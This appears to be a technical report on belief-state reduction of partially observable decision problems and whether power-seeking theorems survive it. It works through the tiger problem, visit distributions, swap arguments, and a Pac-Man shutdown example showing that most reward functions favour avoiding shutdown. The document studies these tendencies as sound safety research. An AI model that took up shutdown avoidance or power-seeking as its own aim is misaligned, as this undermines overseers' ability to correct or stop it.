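# Belief-state reduction of partially observable decision problems and whether power-seeking theorems survive it

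## Partially observable problems and belief states

In many decision problems, the agent cannot observe the true state. The standard remedy is to rewrite such a problem as a fully observable one, in which the state is the agent's probability distribution over the hidden states. Alexander Turner and co-authors have proved that, in finite problems with an observable state and certain symmetries, most goals an agent could have make it optimal to seek power, roughly in the sense of keeping options open. To determine whether those theorems still hold when probability distributions replace states, we first need to know how the replacement works.

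### Visible and hidden states

A Markov decision process (MDP) models an agent that always knows which state it is in. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions, a transition function and a reward function. The transition function T(s, a, s′) is the probability of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, and the reward function R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for taking that action in that state. Given the current state and action, earlier states and actions don't affect what happens next, which is called the Markov property.

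The agent wants a large total of reward over time. With an unlimited future the sum could diverge, so a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 shrinks a reward that lies t steps ahead by the factor γᵗ. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best total that any policy can achieve from s is the optimal value V(s), which satisfies

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) V(s′) ].

A partially observable MDP (POMDP) keeps all of this, except that the agent can't observe s directly. Monahan (1982), in *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, adapts an older picture of the MDP as a frog jumping between lily pads. In a POMDP, fog covers the pond and the frog no longer knows which pad it is on. The model adds a finite set Ω of observations, an observation function O(s′, a, o) that gives the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′, and a starting belief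 b₀, which is the agent's initial probabilities for the hidden states. The agent knows T, O and R perfectly, and Monahan uses this to distinguish POMDPs from problems in which the decision maker has to learn the transition probabilities.

The simplest way to act under partial observability is to choose each action from the latest observation alone. Kaelbling and colleagues dismiss this for a robot in an office building, since it would do the same thing in every corridor that looks the same. Whitehead and Ballard (1991), in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*, named this problem perceptual aliasing, where two or more hidden states produce the same observation, so the agent cannot tell them apart at that moment. Chrisman (1992), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing*, uses the term more narrowly, for situations that look alike but call for different responses, as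 when a robot that can only see forward has to decide whether to back up to a charger behind it. The wider sense is more useful here, because whether two states call for different responses depends on the goal, and the power-seeking theorems cover many goals.

The definition says "at that moment" because memory can supply information that the current observation lacks. The hotel guest who remembers pressing the button for the fifth floor has good evidence about where the corridor is, even though nothing in the corridor shows it. In the lecture slides *Partially Observable Control & Stateful Partially Observable RL (PORL)*, Baisero shows a small maze with look-alike cells in which a fixed rule from observations to actions reaches the goal from only one side, while a fixed rule with memory reaches it from both.

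### Updating the belief

In Kaelbling and colleagues' approach, the agent keeps a belief state b, a probability distribution over S given everything it has done and observed. Keeping only the most likely state is not enough, because that doesn't record how uncertain the agent is, and an agent that is lost may do best to read a map or ask for directions.

Suppose the agent holds belief b, takes action a and then observes o. Before the observation arrives, its probability of having landed in s′ is Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s), which adds up the ways of getting there from each state it might have been in. The observation counts in favour of the states that tend to produce it. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies by O(s′, a, o) and rescales so that the new probabilities sum to one:

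b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | b, a).

The denominator sums the numerator over all s′ and equals the probability the agent assigned to o before observing it.

The tiger problem of Kaelbling and colleagues is a simple example of the rule. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. It can open the left door, open the right door, or listen. Opening the door with the reward yields 10, opening the door with the tiger yields −100, and listening yields −1. Listening doesn't move the tiger, and it indicates the correct side with probability 0.85. Opening either door ends the round, and the tiger is then placed at random behind one of the two doors with equal probability.

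Let p be the agent's probability that the tiger is on the left, and let it start at 0.5. If the agent hears the tiger on the left, then

p = 0.85 × 0.5 / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85.

A second sound from the left gives

p = 0.85 × 0.85 / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) = 0.7225 / 0.745 ≈ 0.97.

If the second sound had come from the right, p would have gone back to 0.5. Each sound from the left multiplies the odds by 0.85/0.15, or 17/3, and each sound from the right divides them by the same number, so p depends only on the difference between the two counts.

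Listening leaves the tiger where it is, so the tiger problem doesn't show how the update rule handles motion. A second example from the same paper does. Four squares lie in a row, the third is the goal, and the other three look identical. The actions east and west work with probability 0.9 and otherwise move the agent the opposite way; at an end of the row, a blocked move leaves it in place. An agent that starts with probability 1/3 on each ordinary square, goes east and does not see the goal then assigns probabilities 0.1, 0.45, 0 and 0.45 to the four squares in order. After a second such step, the probabilities are about 0.1, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The agent has become fairly confident that it is at the eastern end, even though both observations were the same.

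### The belief MDP

The update rule turns one belief into the next, which is almost enough to define a new decision problem, the belief MDP. Its states are the belief states and its actions are those of the POMDP. If there are N hidden states, a belief is a list of N non-negative numbers that sum to one, so the beliefs form a simplex of N − 1 dimensions, which is a line segment for two hidden states and a triangle for three. As Monahan points out, the belief MDP has uncountably many observable states even though the POMDP has only finitely many hidden ones.

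For the transitions, fix a belief b and an action a. The only chance left in the next step lies in which observation arrives, since b, a and o together determine the new belief. The probability of moving from b to b′ is thus the total probability of all observations whose update leads to b′:

τ(b, a, b′) = Σ Pr(o | b, a), summed over every o that turns b into b′.

The sum over observations is needed because different observations can lead to the same belief. In the tiger problem, opening a door produces either sound with equal probability whatever the state, and the agent assigns probability 0.5 to each state after hearing either sound.

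The reward is an average over the hidden states, weighted by the belief:

ρ(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) R(s, a).

Kaelbling and colleagues acknowledge that this looks odd, as if the agent were rewarded just for believing it is in a good state. But if the agent's model is correct, its beliefs match the true frequencies with which it occupies each hidden state, so ρ is the reward it actually gets on average. If the model is wrong, ρ may differ from that average. The formula also restricts how rewards can vary across beliefs, because for each action, N numbers determine the reward at every point of the simplex.

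The table gives a few entries of the tiger problem's belief MDP, calculated from the figures above.

| Probability of tiger on left | Action | Expected reward | Next belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | listen | −1 | 0.85 or 0.15, with probability 0.5 each |
| 0.85 | listen | −1 | 0.97 with probability 0.745; 0.50 with probability 0.255 |
| 0.85 | open right door | −6.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.97 | open right door | about +6.7 | 0.50 |

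It takes two agreeing sounds to make opening a door worth the risk. Listening is worthwhile because it leads to beliefs from which the agent can get better rewards, just as a step down a corridor can be worthwhile in an ordinary MDP. The model does not treat information-gathering actions as a special kind.

### Why the belief is enough

An agent that maximises expected reward can discard a history of a thousand actions and observations and keep only its belief, a short list of probabilities, without losing anything. The belief is a sufficient statistic for the history, which means that once the agent has the belief, it can learn nothing more about the current hidden state from the rest of the history.

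Mahajan gives a full proof in the chapter *Introduction* of his course notes on POMDPs. He first shows that the belief depends on the agent's actions and observations, but not on the policy used to choose those actions. The probability of a history includes a policy factor for each action. Because the agent chose each action based on what it had observed, these factors are the same for every sequence of hidden states that could have produced the history, so they cancel in Bayes' rule.

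Three facts then follow for any history with belief b. The expected reward of action a is ρ(b, a). The probability of the next observation o is Pr(o | b, a). And the next belief, call it b′, depends only on b, a and o. The rest is induction on the number of steps left. With no steps left, every history is worth zero. Suppose that with n steps left the best achievable value depends on the history only through the belief, and write it Vₙ(b). With n + 1 steps left, taking a and then acting optimally is worth

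ρ(b, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | b, a) Vₙ(b′).

This expression depends on the history only through b, so its maximum over actions does too. Mahajan minimises costs over a finite horizon, but the argument is the same for rewards. It extends to an infinite discounted horizon because everything after step n can change the total by at most γⁿ/(1 − γ) times the largest possible reward or penalty.

Later papers credit several researchers with this result. Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965) is among the earliest work. Sawaki and Ichikawa, reviewing that early work, describe his model as having finite states, finite actions and a finite horizon, and they credit Dynkin with showing that the state probabilities suffice. Monahan credits Striebel with a proof that covers a wide class of control problems, and cites Åström, among others, for the theorem that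 the beliefs themselves form a Markov process. Kaelbling and colleagues trace sufficiency partly to Smallwood and Sondik's *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (1973). According to Sawaki and Ichikawa, Smallwood and Sondik independently reached results similar to Åström's.

The proof requires the randomness in the movement and in the observations to be independent from step to step, an assumption Mahajan calls critical. If the agent also sees the rewards it collects, they have to count as part of the observation, since otherwise the history contains evidence that the belief omits. The objective also has to be an expected sum of rewards that depend on the hidden state and the action. An agent maximizing its chance of passing a target total would have to keep track of how much it had probably earned so far, which b leaves out.

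Replacing the full history with the belief loses nothing, but an agent that could see the hidden state might still do better. Kori and Watanabe (2026), in *From Coalgebraic Determinization to Belief Construction for Partial Observability*, give an example. A first action earns 1 and leads with equal probability to one of two states that produce the same observation. In one state, action a gives a reward of 1 and action b gives 0; in the other, a gives 0 and b gives 2. An agent that cannot tell the states apart should choose b, for an expected total of 1 + ½ × 2 = 2. An agent that saw the state would choose the rewarded action each time and expect 5/2. The optimal value in the belief MDP is 2, because the belief MDP keeps the original limits on what the agent can observe.

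### How many beliefs an agent can reach

The simplex of all beliefs is uncountable, but an agent with a fixed starting belief will never visit most of it. Each step adds one action and one observation to the history, so there are at most (|A| × |Ω|)ⁿ histories of n steps, where |A| and |Ω| are the numbers of possible actions and observations. Each history produces exactly one belief, so the agent can reach only finitely many beliefs within any finite horizon, often far fewer than the bound allows. In the tiger problem, 3 actions and 2 observations give 6 combinations per step, and therefore 216 histories of three steps. These histories lead to only seven different beliefs, because the belief depends only on the difference between the numbers of left and right sounds since the agent last opened a door, which ranges from −3 to 3.

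Without a limit on the horizon the count can become infinite, and two hidden states are enough. The calculation, worked out here from the tiger model, is short. Let the agent start at 0.5 and keep listening, and let k be the number of left sounds minus the number of right sounds. The odds that the tiger is on the left are then (17/3)ᵏ to 1, so

p = (17/3)ᵏ / (1 + (17/3)ᵏ).

This number is different for every whole number k, and the agent can reach every k with positive probability. It can therefore reach infinitely many beliefs by repeating a single action. It never becomes certain, because p is never exactly 0 or 1. The reachable beliefs are still countable, meaning they can be listed in a sequence. The reachable beliefs are countable in every POMDP with finitely many actions and observations and a fixed starting belief.

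The set of reachable beliefs can also be finite. In Kori and Watanabe's example, the agent reaches only four beliefs because the last observation always reveals the state. An optimal agent may use only a few of the beliefs it could reach. In the policy that Kaelbling and colleagues computed for the discounted tiger problem, the agent starts at a belief of 0.5, listens until it has heard two more sounds from one side than the other, then opens the door on the side with fewer sounds. It only ever holds five beliefs, corresponding to k from −2 to 2.

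These five beliefs depend on the rewards and on how accurately the agent hears. If the tiger cost 1,000 instead of 100, opening a door at 0.97 would have an expected reward of about −20, and a sensible agent would keep listening. When Kaelbling and colleagues lowered the hearing accuracy to 0.65, the agent had to hear the tiger five more times on one side than on the other before acting. Theorems about most goals have to account for every belief that is worth visiting under some goal, so infinite belief sets will need separate treatment.

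### Convex value

The optimal value function V of the belief MDP is convex in the belief, a property with no counterpart in ordinary MDPs. If a belief b is the average of b₁ and b₂, then V(b) is at most the average of V(b₁) and V(b₂).

This is because free information cannot hurt an agent of this kind. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the hidden state is drawn from the distribution b₁ or b₂. An agent that sees the coin can act optimally in either case, so its expected value is the average of V(b₁) and V(b₂). An agent that does not see the coin holds the averaged belief b and must choose one plan for both cases. The first agent could ignore the coin and follow that same plan, so it does at least as well. The argument holds for both finite and infinite horizons.

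At a finite horizon, the optimal value is a piecewise linear and convex function of the belief, as Smallwood and Sondik proved in 1973. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a complete plan for t steps as a policy tree, with an action at the top, a branch for each observation that may follow, another action at the end of each branch, and so on. If the true state is s, a given tree p has an expected value α(s), calculated from T, O and R. An agent with belief b that follows the tree can therefore expect Σₛ b(s) α(s), which is linear in b. The optimal value at b is the value of the best tree. Since there are finitely many trees, the optimal value function is the maximum of finitely many linear functions, which is piecewise linear and convex. Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information II* (1969) was an earlier paper on convexity.

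With one step left in the tiger problem there are three trees, one for each action. Opening the right door is worth 110p − 100, opening the left door is worth 10 − 110p, and listening is worth −1, so

V₁(p) = max(110p − 100, −1, 10 − 110p).

The graph falls from 10 at both ends to −1 at p = 0.1 and p = 0.9, and is flat between them. With two steps left there are 27 possible trees (three actions at each of three decision points), but Kaelbling and colleagues find that only five are best for some value of p, and all five begin with listening. An agent that opened a door first would reset the problem and have to take its last step with no information about the new state, so it does better to listen first and open a door, if at all, on the second step.

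Kaelbling and colleagues explain the trough by saying that an uncertain agent cannot choose its actions well and so tends to earn less. This is right for the tiger problem, where being certain of either state is equally good. But if one hidden state is bad, being sure of it is worth less than suspecting it, and the trough tilts, so certainty is not always worth more than doubt. Convexity implies only that a belief is worth no more than the weighted average of the values of beliefs that average out to it.

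Over an infinite horizon, the value function is still convex, but it can have infinitely many linear pieces, in which case no finite list of plans describes it exactly. When γ is below 1, a long enough finite horizon still approximates it as closely as desired. In *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over the Infinite Horizon*, Sondik (1978) identified a class of "finitely transient" policies whose value functions have finitely many linear pieces even over an infinite horizon. The tiger problem has a finitely transient optimal policy. When Kaelbling and colleagues solved the problem for increasingly long horizons, the structure of the solution stopped changing at step 56.

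## What the power-seeking theorems prove and what they assume

A belief MDP is still an MDP, but whether the power-seeking theorems apply to it unchanged depends on what their proofs use. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which appeared at NeurIPS in 2021, gives those proofs.

### Visit distributions

Turner and colleagues fix the states, actions and transition probabilities of an MDP and vary its reward function. Each reward function assigns one number to each state, whereas those in the POMDPs above assign one to each pair of state and action. Listing the numbers in a fixed order of states gives a reward vector r.

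Suppose the agent starts in state s and follows a policy π that assigns one action to each state. The visit distribution f of that policy has one entry per state, which is the discounted number of steps the agent expects to spend there:

f(s′) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s′), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

The entries add up to 1/(1 − γ), so f is not a probability distribution despite its name. Since the agent collects r(s′) at every step it spends in s′, the value of the policy is the dot product of the two vectors:

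V(s) = f · r = Σ f(s′) r(s′), summed over all states s′.

This separates the environment from the goal, because the transitions and the policy determine f and the goal determines r. The agent's option set at s is the set of visit distributions it can produce from s, and the optimal value at s is the largest dot product between r and a member of that set.

The paper's running example contains two pairs of states, which this report calls L1 and L2, and R1 and R2. From L1 the agent can stay or move to L2, but from L2 it has to return to L1. From either R1 or R2 it can stay or move to the other. With γ = ½, the visit distributions are as follows.

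| Start | Plan | Discounted steps in the starting state | Discounted steps in its partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | stay | 2 | 0 |
| L1 | alternate | 4/3 | 2/3 |
| R1 | stay | 2 | 0 |
| R1 | alternate | 4/3 | 2/3 |
| R1 | move to R2 and stay there | 1 | 1 |

Alternating from R1 is never the only best plan. Its row is one third of the "stay" row plus two thirds of the "move" row, so whatever the rewards are, one of those two plans does at least as well. Turner and colleagues call a visit distribution non-dominated if it is strictly better than all the others for some reward function and discount rate. They can ignore dominated distributions because leaving them out never changes the optimal value. From L1, alternating is non-dominated because the agent cannot settle in L2.

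### Copies, orbits and "most"

Swapping the labels L1 and R1, and also L2 and R2, turns the two options at L1 into two of the three options at R1, so the option set at R1 contains a copy of the option set at L1. In general, an option set B contains a copy of an option set A if some relabelling of the states turns A into a subset of B. Each state must either swap labels with one other state or keep its own, so that relabelling twice restores the original labels. Relabelling can move probabilities between states but not change them, so an option that reaches two states with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 is never a copy of one that reaches a single state for certain.

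Relabelling the states also permutes the entries of a reward vector. The orbit of a reward function consists of every reward function that assigns the same rewards to the states in some order. If there are N states and all the rewards differ, the orbit has N! members.

The word "most" in the theorems has a technical meaning, set out in definition 6.5 of the paper. Take two quantities g₁ and g₂ that depend on the reward function, such as the best value available within each of two option sets. Then g₁ is at least g₂ "for most" reward functions if, in every orbit,

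number of members with g₁ > g₂ ≥ number of members with g₁ < g₂.

This is weaker than the everyday sense of "most". Ties count for neither side, and an even split satisfies the inequality. Each member of the orbit counts once, regardless of how likely anyone is to choose it as a goal. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some members may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. But the inequality has to hold in every orbit, so it doesn't depend on which rewards we start from.

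The definition also covers uncertainty about the goal, because it applies to probability distributions over reward functions, which have orbits too. A single known reward function is the special case where that function has probability 1.

### The swap argument

The theorems rest on a short argument. For any set X of visit distributions and reward vector r, let m(X, r) be the largest value of x · r for x in X. Suppose B contains φA, the copy of A under a relabelling φ, and write φr for the relabelled reward vector. Suppose also that r favours A, so that m(A, r) > m(B, r).

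Relabelling a visit distribution and a reward vector together leaves their dot product unchanged, because it only reorders the terms of the sum. Since φA is part of B, the best option in B is at least as good as the best in φA. Therefore

m(B, φr) ≥ m(φA, φr) = m(A, r).

Now go back to the original rewards. The set φA is still part of B. Relabelling φA and r together gives A and φr, because φ undoes itself, so

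m(B, r) ≥ m(φA, r) = m(A, φr).

Putting the two lines together with the assumption gives

m(B, φr) ≥ m(A, r) > m(B, r) ≥ m(A, φr).

So φr favours B. Two different reward functions stay different after the same relabelling, so each member of the orbit that favours A has its own partner that favours B. Therefore, at least as many members favour B as favour A.

The second line holds only because φ swaps labels in pairs. An example worked out for this report shows how the result can fail when the relabelling rotates three labels instead. Suppose A contains one option, which reaches states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0, 1/3 and 2/3, and B contains one option, with probabilities 2/3, 0 and 1/3. Rotating the labels turns A into B. Suppose also that one state has a reward of 1 and the others 0. If the reward is on state 1, B has the higher expected reward, 2/3 to 0. If it is on state 2, A's is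 higher, 1/3 to 0, and if it is on state 3, A's is again higher, 2/3 to 1/3. A therefore does better in two of the three cases, although B is A with its labels rotated.

### Shutdown against two ways of surviving

The simplest case has three final outcomes. One is shutdown, and the other two require the agent to survive. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this case with Pac-Man, in which the player can die to a nearby ghost or stay alive and reach either a cherry or an apple. The paper assigns rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes in all six possible ways.

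| Shutdown | Cherry | Apple | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | shutdown |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | shutdown |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | survive |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | survive |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | survive |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | survive |

Survival is best in 4 of the 6 permutations. Any three distinct rewards give the same count, because shutdown is best only when it has the highest reward. Swapping the rewards of shutdown and the cherry turns each of the two rows where shutdown is best into a row where survival is best. This swap alone proves only that survival is best at least as often as shutdown. The two-to-one ratio comes from also using the swap with the apple.

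The conclusion still holds when some rewards are equal, although there are fewer distinct arrangements. Rewards of 1, 0 and 0 have three arrangements, and survival is better in two of them. Rewards of 1, 1 and 0 also have three, and survival is better in one and ties in the other two. If all three rewards are equal, the only arrangement is a tie.

### Power as average optimal value

The count explains why agents with many different goals would make the same choice, but it doesn't yet measure power. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals and measure it by averaging the optimal value over a distribution D of reward functions, all of whose rewards lie within fixed bounds:

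POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)],

where E is the average over reward functions R drawn from D, and V(s) is the optimal value at s under R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent collects that reward just for starting in s and has no control over it. The factor in front converts the remaining discounted total into an average reward per step, so POWER stays finite as γ approaches 1. It can never exceed the average, over D, of the highest reward at any state.

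Suppose D draws each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. At a terminal state, which the agent can never leave, POWER is ½, the average of one draw. At R1 the agent can settle in whichever state of the pair has the higher reward, so POWER is 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. At L1 POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.61 at γ = ½. This is lower than at R1 because an agent that prefers L2 can be there only every other step.

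These rankings depend on D. If D puts all its probability on reward functions that reward only the terminal state, that state has the most POWER. The theorems therefore compare POWER across orbits of distributions, applying the same swap argument to averages over D instead of single values.

In this form it gives proposition 6.6. If the option set at s contains a copy of the non-dominated options at s′, then at every discount rate from 0 to 1, s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most bounded distributions. If s also has a non-dominated option outside the copy, the reverse relation fails for discount rates strictly between 0 and 1. R1 meets both conditions relative to L1, because moving to R2 and staying there has no counterpart on the left.

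The reverse relation fails only if s wins outright in at least one orbit. It need not win outright in every orbit, since a reward function that treats all states alike always produces a tie. The comparisons are also only pairwise. Turner and colleagues point out that although the terminal state usually has less POWER than L1, and L1 usually has less than R1, most distributions need not put all three in that order.

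### From power to optimal action

A state can have high POWER without being the best next step for most goals. Turner explained this in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* (TurnTrout, 2019), after Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy found a problem with his interpretation of an earlier theorem. For example, a student can go to college and then choose between two careers, or go to trade school for a third career, with the option of attending college afterwards. Trade school gives the student more power because it keeps all three careers available. But if every way of rewarding the careers is equally likely, the student should go straight to college two thirds of the time. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues give a small environment in which one move leads to POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the move to higher POWER is optimal with probability only 1/3.

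Proposition 6.9 therefore gives separate conclusions for POWER and optimality. It compares two actions, a and a′, at a state s, and assumes that the option set after a contains a copy of the option set after a′. Each conclusion has its own side condition, and under that condition it holds for every discount rate from 0 to 1.

The conclusion about POWER is that a leads to at least as much expected POWER as a′ for most bounded distributions, provided the agent can't return to s after taking a′. The option set after a′ contains only policies that choose a′ on every visit to s, so it would understate what the agent could do if it could return to s and choose differently.

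The conclusion about optimality is that, for most distributions, a is optimal at least as often as a′. It requires that no other action at s can lead to any state reachable after a or a′, except actions with exactly the same transition probabilities as a or a′. This condition is needed because the swap argument compares only A with B, but an optimal action must also match or beat every other action, and swapping labels can change the value of those other actions.

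An example calculated for this report shows the kind of failure the condition rules out. Let a′ lead to terminal state 1 and a to terminal state 2, so that swapping the labels 1 and 2 turns each option set into the other. Add a third action that leads to state 2 with probability ¾ and to terminal state 3 with probability ¼. Of the six ways to assign rewards of 2, 1 and 0 to the terminal states, a′ is the best action in three, a in two and the third action in one. The third action usually leads to the same state as a, so it tends to do well when a does. In the one case where it is best, a would have been best without it. If we include the starting state and permute rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3 over all four states, the counts are 12, 8 and 4. So a′ is best more often than a, even though a's option set contains a copy of the option set of a′.

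The copy requirement is also hard to meet because visit distributions depend on timing. In the college example, a student who goes to trade school before college reaches the college careers one step later than by going straight to college. Relabelling can't remove this delay, so neither option set contains a copy of the other and proposition 6.9 does not apply.

### The average-reward case

The timing problem disappears when the agent maximizes only its long-run average reward per step. If we multiply a visit distribution by 1 − γ and let γ approach 1, each entry becomes the long-run fraction of time the agent spends in that state. Turner and colleagues call the result a recurrent state distribution. An agent that starts at R1 has three: all its time in R1, all its time in R2, or half in each. The route it takes to its long-run behavior doesn't affect the distribution, because any finite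 number of steps has no weight in the limit.

Theorem 6.13 applies the swap argument to these long-run distributions. Let A and B be two sets of recurrent state distributions that the agent can bring about from s, and let B contain a copy of A. The theorem again restricts third options, requiring that no state in A or B appear in any of the remaining non-dominated recurrent state distributions. The paper calls this disjoint support. Then, for most distributions over reward functions, B is at least as likely as A to contain a long-run outcome that maximises average reward. If B has a non-dominated member outside the copy, the reverse relation fails.

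Corollary 6.14 applies to shutdown. Suppose that from s the agent can, with certainty, reach and stay in either of two different states, x and y. Then, for most distributions over reward functions, avoiding ending up permanently in x is at least as likely to be average-optimal as ending up there permanently. If there is also a third state in which the agent can settle, the reverse relation fails. The proof swaps x and y. One of the sets being compared contains only the outcome of staying in x forever, and the other contains every other outcome, so no outcome falls outside both.

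Shutdown is usually a terminal state in such models, so an agent that enters it stays there. In Pac-Man, moving left into the ghost leads only to the game-over state, while moving elsewhere leaves thousands of long-run outcomes available, so for most reward functions an average-optimal player avoids the ghost. The corollary implies much less about a state where the agent can stay but can also leave. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that can idle in the centre of a room. Average-optimal robots tend not to stay there forever, but they may still pass through.

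Theorem 6.13 concerns the agent's long-run outcomes, and it determines which action to take only in states where the two actions lead to separate sets of those outcomes. Turner and colleagues think such states are reasonably common in environments with irreversible actions. The copies still have to match exactly, and irregular randomness in the environment can prevent this because relabelling can't remove even a small difference in probabilities.

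### Retargetability

The swap argument uses little about MDPs. Its counting step requires only that permuting the goal flips the choice between A and B. Turner and Tadepalli took this condition as a definition. Let f(X | θ) be the probability that a decision procedure with parameter θ brings about an outcome in X. The parameter can be a reward function or any other object that permutations can act on.

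By their definition 3.3, the procedure is simply retargetable from A to B if there is one permutation φ such that, for every θ,

if f(A | θ) > f(B | θ), then f(A | φθ) < f(B | φθ).

The orbit of θ then contains at least as many parameters that favour B as favour A, for the same reason as before. Suppose a procedure takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses A only when the number is 1. Swapping 1 with any other number switches the choice to B, so this procedure is retargetable, whereas one that always chooses A is not.

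Several permutations can give a stronger result. Definition 3.5 calls a procedure n-retargetable from A to B if, for each orbit, there are n permutations φ₁, …, φₙ that meet three conditions:

- each of them turns every parameter in the orbit that favours A into one that favours B;
- the permuted parameters are still among those under consideration;
- two different permutations never produce the same parameter, even from different starting points.

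By theorem 3.6, at least n times as many parameters in each orbit then favour B as favour A. This holds because each permutation turns the k parameters that favour A into k different parameters that favour B, and the third condition prevents these n groups from overlapping. At least nk parameters therefore favour B, so at least n/(n + 1) of the orbit either favours B or is indifferent. In the three-outcome case, the swaps of shutdown with the cherry and with the apple give n = 2, and the count of 4 to 2 meets the bound exactly.

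Turner and colleagues had asked whether an environment with a million suitable swaps would create a stronger tendency than an environment with one. Theorem 3.6 shows that it would if the swaps produce distinct parameters. Having many swaps is not enough without that condition, and Turner and Tadepalli give a counterexample. Their rule favours A for three of the six orderings of three numbers and B for the other three, and any single swap takes an ordering from one group to the other. Two different swaps therefore both reverse every choice of A, but they lead to the same three orderings, so B is favoured in no more orderings than A.

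For choices based on expected utility, n is the number of copies of A that B contains. B contains n copies of A if there are n pairwise relabellings, each of which maps A onto its own part of B and maps each of the other parts onto itself. Turner and Tadepalli show that the n-to-1 bound then holds for any procedure that looks only at the expected utilities of the available options, including some that do not maximise expected utility. If there are options outside A and B, each relabelling must also map the full set of available options onto itself.

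### The assumptions to test

Among future work, Turner and colleagues list partially observable environments and option sets that are only "almost similar". They expect their key conclusions to generalise, but they prove them only for optimal policies in finite MDPs. Theorem 3.6 does not assume a finite environment, yet Turner and Tadepalli write that they don't currently see how to apply it to infinite-state POMDPs. The move from states to beliefs puts pressure on five assumptions:

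1. There are finitely many states. Every reward function then has a finite orbit, and the "most" relation compares two finite counts.
2. The agent observes the state. Its option set includes the result of every rule from states to actions, even a rule that treats two similar-looking states differently.
3. There are finitely many stationary deterministic policies, meaning fixed rules that assign one action to each state. Every option set is then finite, so it has a best member for each reward function, and the agent loses nothing by ignoring dominated options.
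4. The set of goals is closed under permutation. If a reward function counts as a possible goal, so does every rearrangement of its rewards over the states. Theorem 3.6 relaxes this slightly, since only the rearrangements that its proof uses have to be possible goals.
5. The average-reward limit exists. For a finite MDP, Turner and colleagues prove that the set of optimal policies for a given reward function changes only finitely many times as γ varies, so it must settle down before γ reaches 1.

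## Which goals are permuted once states become beliefs

The power-seeking theorems describe what happens under most permutations of a goal, so their meaning depends on what a goal assigns rewards to. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The player has five possible first moves. Suppose all of them except climbing down a ladder lead to death. If a goal assigns rewards to first moves, climbing down gets the highest reward in only a fifth of the permutations, so most permutations favour a fatal move. If it assigns rewards to states of the game, most permutations favour climbing down, because a living player can reach more final states.

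In a finite MDP, the states are the natural things to permute. A POMDP has several candidates, because a goal could assign values to the hidden states, the agent's beliefs about them, or whole sequences of observations.

An example devised for this report distinguishes the candidates. An agent first leaves a machine on or switches it off permanently, then pulls one of three levers. If the machine is on, one lever turns a coin in a closed box heads up, another turns it tails up, and the third tosses it. If the machine is off, the levers do nothing, and "off" counts as a single state. Nothing changes after the lever is pulled. A lamp shows whether the machine is on, but the agent never sees the coin. For goals that consist of rewards, only the long run matters, so the two choice steps don't count.

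### Rewards on hidden states

A reward function r assigns one number to each hidden state, as in the theorems of Turner and colleagues. The reward at a belief b, written ρ(b), is then the average of r weighted by b. If heads is worth 1 and tails 0, an agent that thinks heads has probability p expects a reward of p. So ρ is linear in the belief, and Molloy (2026) points out in *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions* that the rewards of an ordinary POMDP can't take any other form.

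Permutations act on the state rewards r(s), which determine the reward at each belief. Swapping the rewards for heads and tails gives belief p the reward that 1 − p had before, and leaves the reward at p = 0.5 unchanged. With N hidden states, an orbit has at most N! members, however many beliefs the agent can reach. The tiger problem, for example, has infinitely many reachable beliefs but only two hidden states, so each orbit has at most two members. The inequality that defines "most" therefore still compares two finite counts.

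In the machine example, the three long-run states are off, heads and tails. They give the same count as the three outcomes in Pac-Man: if the rewards all differ, leaving the machine on is best in two thirds of the arrangements. Tossing the coin is a dominated option and doesn't change this count, because its expected reward always lies between those of heads and tails.

Elsewhere in their paper, Turner and Tadepalli consider reward functions for Montezuma's Revenge that add up the keys, swords, torches and amulets in the player's inventory, with one weight for each kind of item. They permute only these four weights, even though the game can show a vast number of screens. A reward on hidden states treats a belief in the same way, with the belief's N probabilities in place of the item counts and the values r(s) in place of the weights.

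In many POMDPs, including the tiger problem, rewards depend on the action as well as the state. These rewards fit the same scheme if each state also records the action just taken, but the extra states change which permutations are available. Even when rewards depend only on the state, the swap argument requires suitable symmetries in the environment, which a finite orbit doesn't guarantee.

### Rewards on beliefs

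The definition of a belief MDP does not require ρ to be linear. *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards* (Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues, 2010) introduced the ρPOMDP, which keeps the states, observations and transitions of a POMDP but lets the reward be a possibly nonlinear function of the belief.

Their motive was that some tasks consist of finding something out. One of their examples is locating a hidden object, which an agent can do without ever seeing it, by ruling out every location but one. A reward that depends only on the current state and action can't reflect this success, because the object was in the same place before the search. The designer could include the whole history in the state, but the number of states would become very large.

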